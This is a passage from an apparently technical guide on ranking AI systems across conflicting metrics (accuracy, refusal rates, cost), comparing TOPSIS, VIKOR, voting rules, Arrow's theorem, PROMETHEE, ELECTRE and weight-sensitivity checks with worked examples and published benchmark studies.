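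Finally, closeness has no natural unit. A's lead of 0.067 in the baseline is equivalent to 20 cents per task, since B would draw level if it became that much cheaper. B's lead of 0.014 in min-max TOPSIS can't be converted to a fixed amount of money, because the effect of a one-cent change on closeness depends on the rest of a system's results. Closeness can still be interpreted usefully, since A's score of 0.586 equals that of a system 58.6% of the way up every scale.

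### VIKOR

VIKOR, from the Serbian for "multi-criteria optimisation and compromise solution", combines the two ends of compromise programming. It uses min-max scaling, and its steps are:

1. Calculate each system's shortfall d on every metric.
2. Add up the weighted shortfalls to get S, and take the largest of them as R. These are the distances for p = 1 and p = ∞.
3. Rescale S and R so that the best system gets 0 and the worst gets 1, and combine them:

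Q = v × (S − lowest S)/(highest S − lowest S) + (1 − v) × (R − lowest R)/(highest R − lowest R).

4. Rank the systems by Q, where lower is better.
5. Check whether the leader passes two tests. For acceptable advantage, its Q must be at least 1/(J − 1) below that of the runner-up, where J is the number of systems. For acceptable stability, it must also come first on S or R.

If the leader passes both tests, VIKOR recommends it alone. If the leader fails only the stability test, VIKOR recommends the top two systems. If the leader fails the advantage test, VIKOR recommends every system whose Q is less than 1/(J − 1) above the leader's.

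The parameter v sets the balance between the total shortfall and the worst one. Opricovic and Tzeng describe a v above 0.5 as majority rule, about 0.5 as consensus, and below 0.5 as a veto. With v = 0.5 and equal weights, the results are:

| System | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.400 | 0.133 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.0 |

B leads A by 0.4, less than the required 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5, so VIKOR returns both as compromise solutions. B would be the only solution if v were no higher than about 0.42. If v were above 0.83, A would rank first, but never by enough to exclude B.

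Returning a set is a sensible way to treat a close result, but the required lead depends only on the number of systems, not on the quality of the evidence. It is 0.5 with three systems and 0.05 with 21, whether the evaluator tested each system on 50 requests or 50,000. The number of systems returned therefore does not show whether the data are good enough to separate them.

Opricovic and Tzeng say that a low S gives the "majority" the most utility and a low R gives the "opponent" the least regret. These terms make sense if each metric represents a group of people, such as when one department cares about cost and another about safety. When a single buyer cares about all three metrics, there is no opponent, and R is a penalty for doing badly on one metric.

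Opricovic and Tzeng (2007), in *Extended VIKOR method in comparison with outranking methods*, recommend VIKOR especially when decision makers cannot state their preferences at the start. Their extended version calculates the trade-off rates that the weights imply and lets the user correct them. In the baseline, one point of refusals would be worth 1.2 points of accuracy. These rates apply only to S. The rates in Q are different because R does not change when a system improves outside its worst column.

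### Two published comparisons

In Opricovic and Tzeng's example of a novice climber choosing a mountain, the mountain that TOPSIS ranked first depended on the units of measurement. In the original units, it was also not the one nearest the ideal. The middle mountain was 0.108 from the ideal and 0.280 from the negative-ideal, while the lowest and safest mountain was 0.114 and 0.365 away. The lowest mountain ranked first because its closeness score, which uses both distances, was 0.762, against 0.722 for the middle one.

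VIKOR ranked the middle mountain first in both sets of units. Its S was 0.375 and its R was 0.25, while both rivals scored 0.5 on each measure, so its Q was 0 and theirs was 1. Opricovic and Tzeng report that it is the only recommendation when the weight on risk is between 0.415 and 0.630. A recalculation reproduces that interval only if the required lead in Q is 0.25, but their stated rule requires 0.5 for three options, which narrows the interval to about 0.45 to 0.56.

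Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, apply nine methods to one table of five options and three criteria. No option dominates another. Option 4 has the lowest total shortfall, so a weighted average on a min-max scale would rank it first, but it is the worst of the five on the most heavily weighted criterion. TOPSIS ranks option 2 first and option 4 third. VIKOR ranks option 1 first and option 4 fourth, and returns a set of three options. The data and weights are the same each time, so the three winners differ because the methods differ in how much a single bad result counts.

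### Fixing the reference points

Both methods take their reference points from the systems being compared, so a new system can shift them. Adding the dominated system D from the section on scaling changes both results. In min-max TOPSIS, B rises to 0.712 and C to 0.603, which puts C ahead of A, still at 0.586. In VIKOR, Q becomes 0.55 for A, 0 for B, 0.24 for C and 1 for D, and the required lead falls to 0.33. The recommended set changes from B and A to B and C.

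Fixed goalposts solve this problem for TOPSIS. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024) describes R-TOPSIS, in which the user sets a range for each criterion in advance. Both the scale and the two reference points come from these ranges. With the goalposts from the previous section, B scores 0.627, A 0.611 and C 0.494, whether or not D is included.

Contrary to what Opricovic and Tzeng write, fixing the best and worst values is not enough to avoid the effect in VIKOR, because step 3 still rescales S and R across whichever systems are present. With the baseline endpoints fixed, v set to 0.6 and all three systems included, B has a Q of 0.12 and ranks ahead of A at 0.40, since lower is better. Without C, B's Q rises to 0.60 and A wins. To prevent this, the evaluator must also fix the ranges of S and R, for instance from 0 to their largest possible values.

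This second rescaling may help explain a result in *When Metrics Disagree* (2026), which compares ways of ranking models that fill gaps in knowledge graphs. TOPSIS rankings stayed highly consistent when the researchers removed models or groups of models, while VIKOR's were among the most sensitive. The paper attributes VIKOR's sensitivity to reference points that move with extreme values, but TOPSIS's reference points move too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

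Scaling by a fixed range can make differences between options look too small when the results fill only a small part of that range. Costa and colleagues give the example of grades that can run from 0 to 100 but in practice fall between 15 and 40, where 35 is already high. In their method, TOPSIS-RAD ("ranking according to desires"), the user sets two levels for each criterion. The veto level is the minimum acceptable result, and the method excludes any option that falls below it. The desired level is a cap, so better results earn no extra credit. The method then sets the veto level to 0 and the desired level to 1, and proceeds as ordinary TOPSIS.

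Suppose a buyer sets veto levels of 50% accuracy, 60% refusals and $2.00, and desired levels of 80%, 90% and $0.50. A's scores for accuracy and cost are capped at the desired levels, so it gets no credit for being ten points more accurate or 30 cents cheaper than those levels.

| System | Accuracy | Refusals | Cost | TOPSIS-RAD | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.685 | 0.778 |
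| B | 0.933 | 0.833 | 0.933 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.333 | 1 | 0.533 | 0.592 | 0.622 |

B ranks first by a clear margin, but it also ranks first with a plain average of the same values, so the result in this case comes from the buyer's levels and not from the distance formula.

Costa and colleagues test their method on ten invented options with four criteria. When they add an eleventh, which is worse than nine of the others on every criterion, ordinary TOPSIS moves one option from third place to first and another from sixth to ninth. Under TOPSIS-RAD, the scores of the original options stay the same. However, its ranking does depend on the desired and veto levels. With all desired levels at 80, one option ranks second under one set of veto levels and last of the nine remaining options under another. Costa and colleagues call this intended behaviour, which is fair if the user means the levels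 literally, but a user who picked them roughly should try others.

Anyone who implements the method should also correct an error in the published formulas. For criteria where lower is better, the formulas set the target at 0, but the scaling has already converted the desired level to 1. Following them literally would favor options with high values on these criteria. The examples contain no such criteria, so the error does not affect them.

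### When distance adds something to an average

Researchers already rank AI models with these methods. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026), for example, includes both TOPSIS and VIKOR among its ranking schemes. Whether these methods improve on a weighted average depends on how the buyer views systems that do well on some metrics and poorly on others.

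A buyer can compare A with an imaginary system that is equally far up every scale. The table shows how high that system must score to tie with A under each formula, with equal weights on the baseline scale.

| Formula | Position on every scale | Accuracy | Refusals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (p = 1) | 0.667 | 80.0% | 86.7% | $0.53 |
| TOPSIS with min-max scaling | 0.586 | 77.6% | 84.6% | $0.61 |
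| Distance to the ideal, p = 2 | 0.423 | 72.7% | 80.6% | $0.78 |
| Distance to the ideal, p = ∞ | 0 | 60.0% | 70.0% | $1.20 |

A buyer who would swap A only for the system in the first row doesn't need the other formulas. A buyer who would accept the system in the third row strongly dislikes unevenness, which straight-line distance expresses better than any set of weights. Hardly anyone should accept the even system in the last row, because it is as bad as the worst of the three in every column and A dominates it.

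Distance also suits cases where the ideal point is a real target, such as the service levels in a contract, and the buyer wants to know which system comes nearest to meeting all of them. VIKOR's sets can help a committee that needs a shortlist to negotiate over. A floor is still simpler for a buyer who just wants to rule out a refusal rate of 70%.

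## Ranking by comparing systems in pairs

All the methods so far need a common scale, and the choice of scale has often determined which system wins. An evaluator can avoid this choice by using only the order of the systems on each metric. Switching from dollars to cents, taking logarithms, or recording compliance instead of refusals then makes no difference, because none of these changes which system does better on a metric. As with rank scaling, however, this ignores how far apart the systems are.

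### Metrics as voters

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Its voting rules also work on a decision matrix if the ranking of the systems on each metric, from best to worst, counts as one voter's ballot.

In the Borda count, named after an 18th-century French mathematician, a system gets one point on each metric for every system it beats.

| System | Accuracy | Refusals | Cost | Borda count | Win rate |
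|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 33% |

The last column shows the mean win rate, the chance that a system beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen metric. It equals the Borda count divided by the number of comparisons (here two rivals times three metrics), so the two rules rank the systems in the same order. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) describes the win rate as the usual rule for benchmarks that combine rankings. One such benchmark is HELM, a large collection of language-model tests from Stanford University.

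Pairwise majority compares two systems at a time, and the one that leads on more metrics ranks higher. A beats B on accuracy and cost, so it wins two to one. A also beats C two to one, and B beats C.

Borda count and pairwise majority give different results when system D from the section on scaling is added, with 40% accuracy, 80% refusals and a cost of $2.20. The Borda counts become 6 for A, 6 for B, 5 for C and 1 for D, so A and B tie, as they did under rank scaling, though A still beats B on two of the three metrics. B gained a point on every metric because it dominates D, while A gained nothing on refusals, where D is ahead of it. A second system like D would put B ahead by 9 to 8, so B's developer could take first place by entering two bad products. This can't happen under pairwise majority, because the order of A and B depends only on their own results.

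Majority voting has a different weakness here. Accuracy and cost put the systems in the same order, so together they outvote refusals in every comparison, and A would win even if it refused no harmful requests. If the metrics are weighted and each has less than half of the total weight, any two still outvote the third. A metric with more than half decides every comparison by itself. A therefore wins when the weight on refusals is below 0.5, and C wins when it is above. B never wins because the votes don't record that it is never far behind, whereas a weighted sum on the baseline scale puts it first when the weight on refusals is between 0.4 and 0.6.

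Pairwise totals also don't show whether the same voters lose every time. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the voters are people instead of metrics. Two groups of users have identical pairwise vote totals on six language models, so a leaderboard built from those votes ranks the models identically for both. Every user's favourite is among the top three in one group, while in the other the top three are the models that 40% of the users like least.

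### Cycles and other voting rules

Majority comparisons can also go round in a circle. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from HELM's results on a test of formal logic:

| Model | Accuracy | Time per answer | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 s | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 s | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 s | 1.00 byte |

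If shorter times and answers count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These results form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The Borda count doesn't produce cycles, but here it gives each model 3 points, so they tie.

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues proposed eight voting rules for benchmarks in *Vote'n'Rank* (2022). They tested several of the rules with 30 systems on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests from 2018. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often a new system changed the order of those already ranked. The table gives the average count over 50 runs, along with each rule's result for A, B and C.

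| Rule | What a system's score is | A, B, C | Changes of order on GLUE | Tied systems on GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Number of rivals beaten, summed over metrics | 4, 3, 2 | 7.96 | 0 |
| Dowdall | 1 for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third | 2.33, 1.50, 1.67 | 9.10 | 0 |
| Plurality | Number of first places | 2, 0, 1 | 5.26 | 25 |
| Copeland | Majority wins minus majority defeats | 2, 0, −2 | 2.76 | 6 |
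| Minimax | Most metrics lost in any majority defeat (lower is better) | 0, 2, 2 | 2.94 | 21 |

System A wins under every rule, but Dowdall and plurality rank B last because it never comes first on any metric. Minimax and plurality are stable partly because they leave most systems tied. Adding a system never changed the order of the others under a plain average of the scores, because it doesn't alter their scores.

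On GLUE, all five rules gave the same winner as the average. On SuperGLUE, its harder successor, the Copeland, plurality and Dowdall rules each gave a different one. GLUE's human baseline rose by up to 13 places, depending on the rule.

Rules that count places, such as Borda, have a practical advantage when a test suite is too expensive to run in full, because a smaller set of metrics can stand in for the whole. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) shows that any rule that gives points for places yields nearly the same scores on the smaller set if, for each system and each cut-off, such as the top ten, the share of metrics that place the system above the cut-off stays within a small error e of the original share. The number of metrics needed grows with log(m)/e², where m is the number of systems, and doesn't depend on the size of the original suite.

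### Arrow's theorem

Each of these rules has some defect, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this is unavoidable. Take at least three systems, at least two metrics, and a rule that uses only the ranking on each metric. The rule cannot meet all five of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** it gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is a complete ranking without cycles, though it may contain ties.
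- **Weak Pareto:** a system that is ahead of another on every metric ranks above it overall.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single metric always decides the order of the systems it separates, whatever the other metrics show.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of two systems depends only on how each metric ranks those two.

The Borda count violates the last condition, as adding D showed. Pairwise majority violates social ordering when it produces a cycle. Ranking systems by accuracy alone satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, only the very simplest cases escape the result.

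The theorem doesn't cover a weighted sum with fixed goalposts, because that formula uses the size of the gaps between systems as well as their direction. Suppose B's developer raises its accuracy from 78% to 89% and cuts its cost from $0.60 to $0.25. A is still slightly ahead on both metrics, so a rule that uses only rankings gives the same result as before. With equal weights and goalposts of 0–100% and $2–$0, B's score rises from 0.777 to 0.872 and passes A's 0.833. The formula always gives a complete ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator as long as several metrics have substantial weight. Adding D doesn't change the order of A and B.

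This escape requires gaps that are comparable across metrics, so someone has to decide how many points of accuracy a point of refusals is worth. Rodemann and Blocher (2024) note in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* that one can deny that such information exists when measures have different scales or tests differ in difficulty. Zhang and Hardt warn that an average rewards progress on easy tasks more than on hard ones. An evaluator can work on these problems by choosing scales and weights carefully.

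According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that judging which options are more desirable may require more information than rankings contain. Using only rankings is easier to justify in an election. Choosing an AI system is much closer to Sen's case, because metrics are measurements rather than voters whose wishes the evaluator must respect, and the evaluator can ask a buyer about trade-offs directly. A buyer who can answer those questions has no reason to give up a weighted sum because of Arrow's theorem.

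### Stability when the tests disagree

Arrow's theorem shows that problems can occur, but not how large they are. Zhang and Hardt measured them on 18 benchmarks, 11 that ranked models by win rate and 7 that ranked them by average score. They compared each benchmark's instability with its diversity, a number that is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings look random.

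For the win-rate benchmarks, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models that would most change the order of the top models. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model could move by at least half the length of the list. More diverse benchmarks were less stable, with a correlation of 0.61 between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order.

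For the benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones, again looking for the worst case. The correlation was 0.96. They treat the replacement as an irrelevant change because it doesn't alter the expected order of the models within a task. But random answers shrink all the gaps between models on that task by the same factor, which has the same effect on the average as cutting the task's weight. In their main test, this could cut the weight to as little as 1% of its original value. The result is therefore better read as evidence that weights matter more when tasks disagree. Even when they kept at least half of the answers in every task, one model could move about 45 places on a leaderboard of 100 open models with very diverse tasks.

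Both tests look for the most damaging change, so they don't show what an ordinary new entry would do. Stability also isn't always desirable, since the most stable benchmark in the study consisted of one task copied 100 times.

### How often majority rankings are consistent

Arrow's first condition requires a rule that can handle any combination of rankings, but real metrics may never produce the combinations that cause problems. Gordienko and colleagues tested this using HELM's MMLU results for 23 models from 2024 and earlier. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

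They first searched for cycles among three models on three metrics, and found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects. This count is a poor measure of how common cycles are, because each subject offers roughly 30,000 such combinations. In a second search, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average place on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. This reversed the order of at least one existing pair in 44 subjects. In high-school world history, for example, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models but faster than Claude 3 Opus.

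A test of how often majority works combined 83 sets of three to nine models with 42 sets of three to six metrics, giving 198,702 cases across all subjects. Majority gave a ranking without cycles in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes. The share was lower when more models were compared. With three metrics, it fell from 98.3% for three models to 80.0% for nine. Of the 83 sets, 35 had only three models, so a public leaderboard with dozens of entries would probably produce cycles more often than the overall figure suggests.

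The choice of metrics also mattered. The next table covers the cases with three metrics, where efficiency means time or length.

| Metrics | Single-peaked rankings | Majority ranking without cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy metrics, one efficiency metric | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy metric, two efficiency metrics | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The 99.94% in the second row is less impressive than it looks because the four accuracy metrics are only slightly different ways of checking whether an answer matches the correct one. Any two of them nearly always agree and outvote the third metric. Accuracy and cost outvote refusals in the same way in the running example, so a ranking can be consistent because one of the conflicting metrics never affected it.

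### Single-peaked rankings

Rankings are single-peaked if the systems can be arranged in one order such that, on every metric, results get steadily worse in both directions from that metric's best system. Gordienko and colleagues illustrate this with three models on the subject of human aging. The rows below list the models in such an order.

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
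| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 85.7% | 0.472 s | 1.027 bytes |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 s | 1.000 byte |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 76.2% | 0.380 s | 1.013 bytes |

GPT-4-0613 has the best accuracy, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4-1106. GPT-4-1106 is best on time, and GPT-3.5 is best on length. Although each metric has a different winner, deciding each pair by a majority of the metrics gives a consistent ranking, with GPT-4-0613 first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4-1106 last.

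Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle when there is an odd number of rankings and all are single-peaked. The winner is the system at the middle peak, which here is GPT-4-0613. It beats the model above it on the two metrics that peak in the middle or below, and the model below it on the two that peak in the middle or above.

With only three systems, the condition means that one of them isn't last on any metric. In the running example, that system is B, but in the formal logic example, every model is last on some metric. More generally, Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rankings behind Condorcet's paradox can't be single-peaked.

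A consistent ranking can still be unreasonable. GPT-3.5 finishes above GPT-4-1106, although its accuracy is 9.4 percentage points lower, because it is 0.09 seconds faster and its answers are on average about a hundredth of a byte shorter. A majority vote gives each metric one full vote, however small the difference. I doubt that any buyer would trade that much accuracy for such small gains.

Gordienko and colleagues test two other conditions that rule out cycles. Under group separability, any set of models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks every model in one group above every model in the other. This condition also requires an odd number of metrics. The other condition is that any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models, which rarely holds when accuracy and efficiency both count.

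### What to do when the conditions fail

All three conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a majority ranking may be consistent without them. If none holds, Gordienko and colleagues recommend these steps:

1. Run the majority comparisons anyway. If they form a complete ranking without cycles, publish it.
2. If they don't, check whether one system still beats every other. If so, choose that one.
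3. If there is no such system, find the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. Publish it as a shortlist, with the conflicting comparisons, and choose from it by whatever matters most for the application, such as accuracy.

They applied the steps to HELM, with accuracy, time and length as the metrics, and to two collections of datasets for testing classifiers.

| Benchmark | Cases | At least one condition holds | Complete majority ranking | One system beats all others |
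|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 4,731 | 3,081 | 3,825 | 3,965 |
| PMLB | 63 | 17 | 51 | 60 |
| OpenML | 80 | 4 | 40 | 61 |

OpenML was the hardest test, with seven classifiers judged on accuracy, training time and prediction time. Only four of its 80 datasets met a condition, but 40 gave a complete ranking and another 21 had a clear winner. Of the remaining 19, all but one allowed a shortlist smaller than the full set. However, two of the three metrics measure speed, so a classifier that is faster at both training and prediction always beats a more accurate one, and the procedure does not check whether that balance of metrics is appropriate.

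The results can also depend on which questions are in the test. For the 3,825 HELM cases with a complete ranking, Gordienko and colleagues drew new samples from the original questions and recalculated all three metrics. The winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%. They acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one benchmark and that the other two benchmarks had much less of the helpful structure.

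### PROMETHEE: giving margins a limited role

Outranking methods also compare systems in pairs, but they ask how strongly the metrics support one system over the other. PROMETHEE, which dates from the 1980s, lets the size of a gap matter up to a point. Calders and Van Assche (2016), in *PROMETHEE is Not Quadratic*, set out the version called PROMETHEE II:

1. For each metric, choose an indifference threshold q and a preference threshold p, in the metric's own units. A lead of q or less counts for nothing, and a lead above p counts no more than p.
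2. For each pair of systems, convert a lead of d into a preference degree. It is 0 up to q, (d − q)/(p − q) between the thresholds, and 1 above p.
3. Take the weighted average over the metrics. This gives the overall preference for one system over the other.
4. Average a system's preferences over all its rivals to get its positive flow. Average the rivals' preferences over it to get its negative flow.
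5. Subtract the negative flow from the positive one, and rank the systems by this net flow.

Suppose the buyer sets thresholds of 5 and 15 points for accuracy and refusals, and 10 and 50 cents for cost. A's 12-point lead over B in accuracy becomes (12 − 5)/(15 − 5) = 0.7, and its 40-cent lead in cost becomes (40 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.75. With equal weights, the preference for A over B is (0.7 + 0 + 0.75)/3 = 0.483. B's 15-point lead in refusals becomes 1, so the preference for B over A is 1/3 = 0.333.

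| System | Positive flow | Negative flow | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.575 | 0.333 | 0.242 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.175 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.667 | −0.417 |

A ranks first on net flow. PROMETHEE I, a more cautious version, ranks one system above another only if it is at least as good on both flows. A has the higher positive flow but B has the lower negative flow, so PROMETHEE I doesn't rank A and B against each other and puts both above C.

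The choice of thresholds can determine which system wins. A buyer who regards 50 cents as negligible might set the cost thresholds at 50 cents and $1. A's saving over B then adds nothing to A's score, and B wins by 0.167 to 0.117.

The thresholds also determine what kind of method PROMETHEE is. If both are zero, every lead counts in full, and equal weights give the same order as the Borda count. If q is zero and p is the full range of the column, Opricovic and Tzeng prove that the order is the same as for a weighted sum with min-max scaling. On each metric, the preference for one system over another, minus the reverse preference, is then just the difference between their scaled values. Summing over all rivals gives

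net flow = (n × score − sum of all scores) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of systems and "score" is the weighted sum. In the baseline the net flows are 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and −0.3 for C.

PROMETHEE therefore needs no common unit at the start, but its thresholds create one. With the first set of thresholds, ten points of accuracy cover the same distance as 40 cents, so between the thresholds one point is worth 4 cents. A buyer should check that rate as carefully as the weights in a sum. As with Borda, adding a system can also reverse the order of two others. If D joins under those thresholds, B overtakes A by 0.339 to 0.328.

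### ELECTRE: support and veto

ELECTRE, a family of methods that Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, combines a weighted vote with a veto. In ELECTRE II, as Opricovic and Tzeng describe it, one system outranks another if it passes two tests. The concordance test requires that the metrics on which the first system is at least as good as the second carry a minimum share of the weight, and that those on which it is better carry more weight than those on which it is worse. The discordance test requires that the first system not be too far behind the second on any metric.

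In an example about dams, Opricovic and Tzeng require a support of 0.6 and allow a shortfall of 0.5 of a metric's range. With equal weights, the same limits give these results for the running example:

| Claim | Support | Largest shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A outranks B | 0.667 | 0.6, on refusals | Vetoed |
| A outranks C | 0.667 | 1.0, on refusals | Vetoed |
| B outranks C | 0.667 | 0.4, on refusals | Holds |

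The reverse claims all fail because their support is only 0.333. B eliminates C, and A can't be compared with either of them, so the buyer has to choose between A and B on other grounds.

With a veto, accuracy and cost can no longer outweigh a large enough shortfall on refusals. But the veto is a cut-off, so a small change in the allowed shortfall can change the result. If the buyer allowed a shortfall of 0.6 instead of 0.5, A would outrank B. B would still outrank C, but A would not outrank C, so the results wouldn't form a ranking even though they contain no cycle.

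A veto also differs from a floor on refusals. It blocks A because B refuses 15 points more, so it would have no effect if every system on the list refused 70%. The veto suits a buyer who would accept 70% if nothing much better were available, but a buyer who finds that rate unacceptable in itself needs the floor.

Refusing to compare some pairs can leave much of the ranking undecided. The dam example compares six hydropower designs for the Drina River on eight criteria, including profit, homes to relocate and environmental protection. With equal weights, concordance alone settles 14 of the 15 pairs. Adding the veto reduces that to five and eliminates only two designs. PROMETHEE with full-range thresholds ranks all six on the same data and puts a system of three reservoirs first. The project's decision makers also preferred that design. Opricovic and Tzeng mention that it could be built in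 two phases, an advantage that was not among the eight criteria.

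## Testing whether the ranking survives other reasonable choices

Weighted sums, distances and votes have disagreed about which of A, B and C is best, although the results of the three systems never changed. A publisher picks one scale, one set of weights and one formula, then prints one ranking. Anyone who has the decision matrix can check how much of that ranking would survive other defensible choices, in this order:

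1. Vary the weight on one metric and note where the winner changes.
2. Sample many complete sets of weights.
3. Drop one metric at a time.
4. Change the scaling and the formula, separately and then together.
5. Add and remove systems.
6. Resample the test questions.

Steps 1 to 5 test how much the ranking depends on the choices made in building the score. Step 6 tests how much it depends on chance, since other questions would have given slightly different results.

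Most readers can ignore a swap between two nearly equal systems in the middle of a long list, but they should worry if the winner changes under settings a sensible buyer might have chosen.

### Varying one weight

Let w be the weight on refusals, and split the rest equally between accuracy and cost.

| Scale | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | w below 0.40 | w from 0.40 to 0.60 | w above 0.60 |
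| Goalposts of 0–100% and $2.00–$0 | w below 0.52 | w from 0.52 to 0.71 | w above 0.71 |

With equal weights, w is 0.333, so on the baseline scale A loses first place if w rises by 0.067. Few buyers know their weights that precisely. In the section on judgement, one buyer's weight on refusals was 0.5, 0.611 or 0.648 depending on the method of asking, a difference large enough to change the winner from B to C.

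A switching point is easier to judge as a trade-off rate. At w = 0.4 on the baseline scale, one point of refusals is worth 1.6 points of accuracy or 5.3 cents per task. A buyer who would give up more than that for a point of refusals should prefer B to A. C overtakes B when a point of refusals is worth 3.6 points of accuracy or 12 cents per task.

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) calculates the point at which first place changes on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents in simulated conversations. The score is the success rate minus a penalty for each dollar an agent spends per conversation. Among four agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first until the penalty reaches 5.14 percentage points of success per dollar, and then o4-mini does. A company can compare that figure with what a failed conversation costs it.

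### Sampling many sets of weights

Varying one weight at a time keeps the others in a fixed proportion. To vary them all together, an evaluator can draw thousands of random sets of weights and count how often each system ranks first. One way to draw three weights is to cut a stick of length 1 at two random points and use the lengths of the pieces, which makes all sets of weights equally likely.

The running example needs no simulation. Any given weight exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so the weight on refusals exceeds 0.6 with probability 0.4² = 0.16 and exceeds 0.4 with probability 0.6² = 0.36. On the baseline scale, A wins 64% of the draws, B 20% and C 16%.

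These figures measure only the share of possible weightings under which each system ranks first, and they change with how the evaluator draws the weights. The 64% for A is not the probability that A is the best system, because the buyer's priorities are not random. For a helpline that gives refusals a weight of 0.7, C is always the best choice on this scale.

| How the evaluator draws the weights | A | B | C |
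|---|---|---|---|
| All sets of weights equally likely | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| Weight on refusals uniform from 0 to 1, rest split equally | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Three uniform random numbers, each divided by their sum | 65% | 27% | 7% |
| All sets equally likely, with a duplicate refusal test added | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| All sets equally likely, keeping those with refusals highest | 4% | 48% | 48% |

The OECD uses the third row's method, with 10,000 draws, to study how weights affect an index's correlation with other measures. This method rarely produces extreme weights, which lowers C's share. The fourth row shows that A's share in the first row is large partly because two of the three columns favour A.

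The last row is the most useful for a buyer who knows that refusals matter most but can't give numerical weights. It nearly rules out A and leaves a choice between B and C. If the evaluator samples from weights that actual users have stated, a share of 64% for A means that A scores highest for 64% of those users.

### Dropping one metric at a time

Without accuracy, refusals and cost each get half the weight. On the baseline scale, B then wins with a score of 0.6, while A and C each score 0.5. Dropping cost instead gives the same scores, and dropping only refusals leaves A first. A's win therefore depends on including both accuracy and cost, the two metrics on which it leads.

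*FinTrace* passes this test far more comfortably. Its builders removed each of the nine metrics in turn, ranked the 13 models again and compared the result with the published order using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / number of pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Five of the nine removals left the ranking unchanged, and the other four gave a tau of 0.974. The same three models stayed in the top three every time.

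Thirteen models form 78 pairs, so a tau of 0.974 means that exactly one pair swapped order, since (77 − 1)/78 = 0.974. Tau counts every pair equally, so it would be just as high if first and second place had swapped, even though a buyer may care only about the winner. An evaluator should therefore report whether the winner changed, and which model replaced it, alongside any correlation. In *FinTrace*, dropping the step-efficiency metric moved Qwen3.5-397B into the top five in place of KiMi-2.5, which would matter to someone drawing up a shortlist of five.

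The ranking is stable mainly because the metrics agree. At the published precision, the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, dominates eight of the other twelve models, including second-placed Claude Sonnet 4.6, so no set of positive weights could put any of those eight ahead of it. Two of the metrics, one for choosing the right tools and one for the relevance of the tool calls, have a correlation of 0.99 across the 13 models, so removing either loses little information. This stability shows that the weights hardly matter for these models. It doesn't show that the weights are good, and it would not extend to comparisons where the metrics conflict.

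Dropping one metric at a time can also miss a conflict that matters. Third-placed GPT-5.4 beats Opus on the factual correctness of the final answer, by 3.00 to 2.65 on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4 would rank first if that metric had more than about 48% of the weight and the other eight shared the rest equally. A bank that mainly wants correct answers could reasonably choose such a weight, but dropping one of the nine metrics only raises the weight of each remaining metric from 11.1% to 12.5%.

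### Changing the scaling and the formula

Testing one choice at a time can miss combinations that change the ranking. Suppose a publisher uses equal weights, a weighted average, and goalposts of 0–100% and $2.00–$0. The table shows how the ranking responds if a reader changes the scale, the formula, or both.

| | Weighted average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goalposts | A wins, 0.833 to 0.777 | A wins, 0.828 to 0.774 |
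| Baseline scale | A wins, 0.667 to 0.600 | B wins, 0.600 to 0 |

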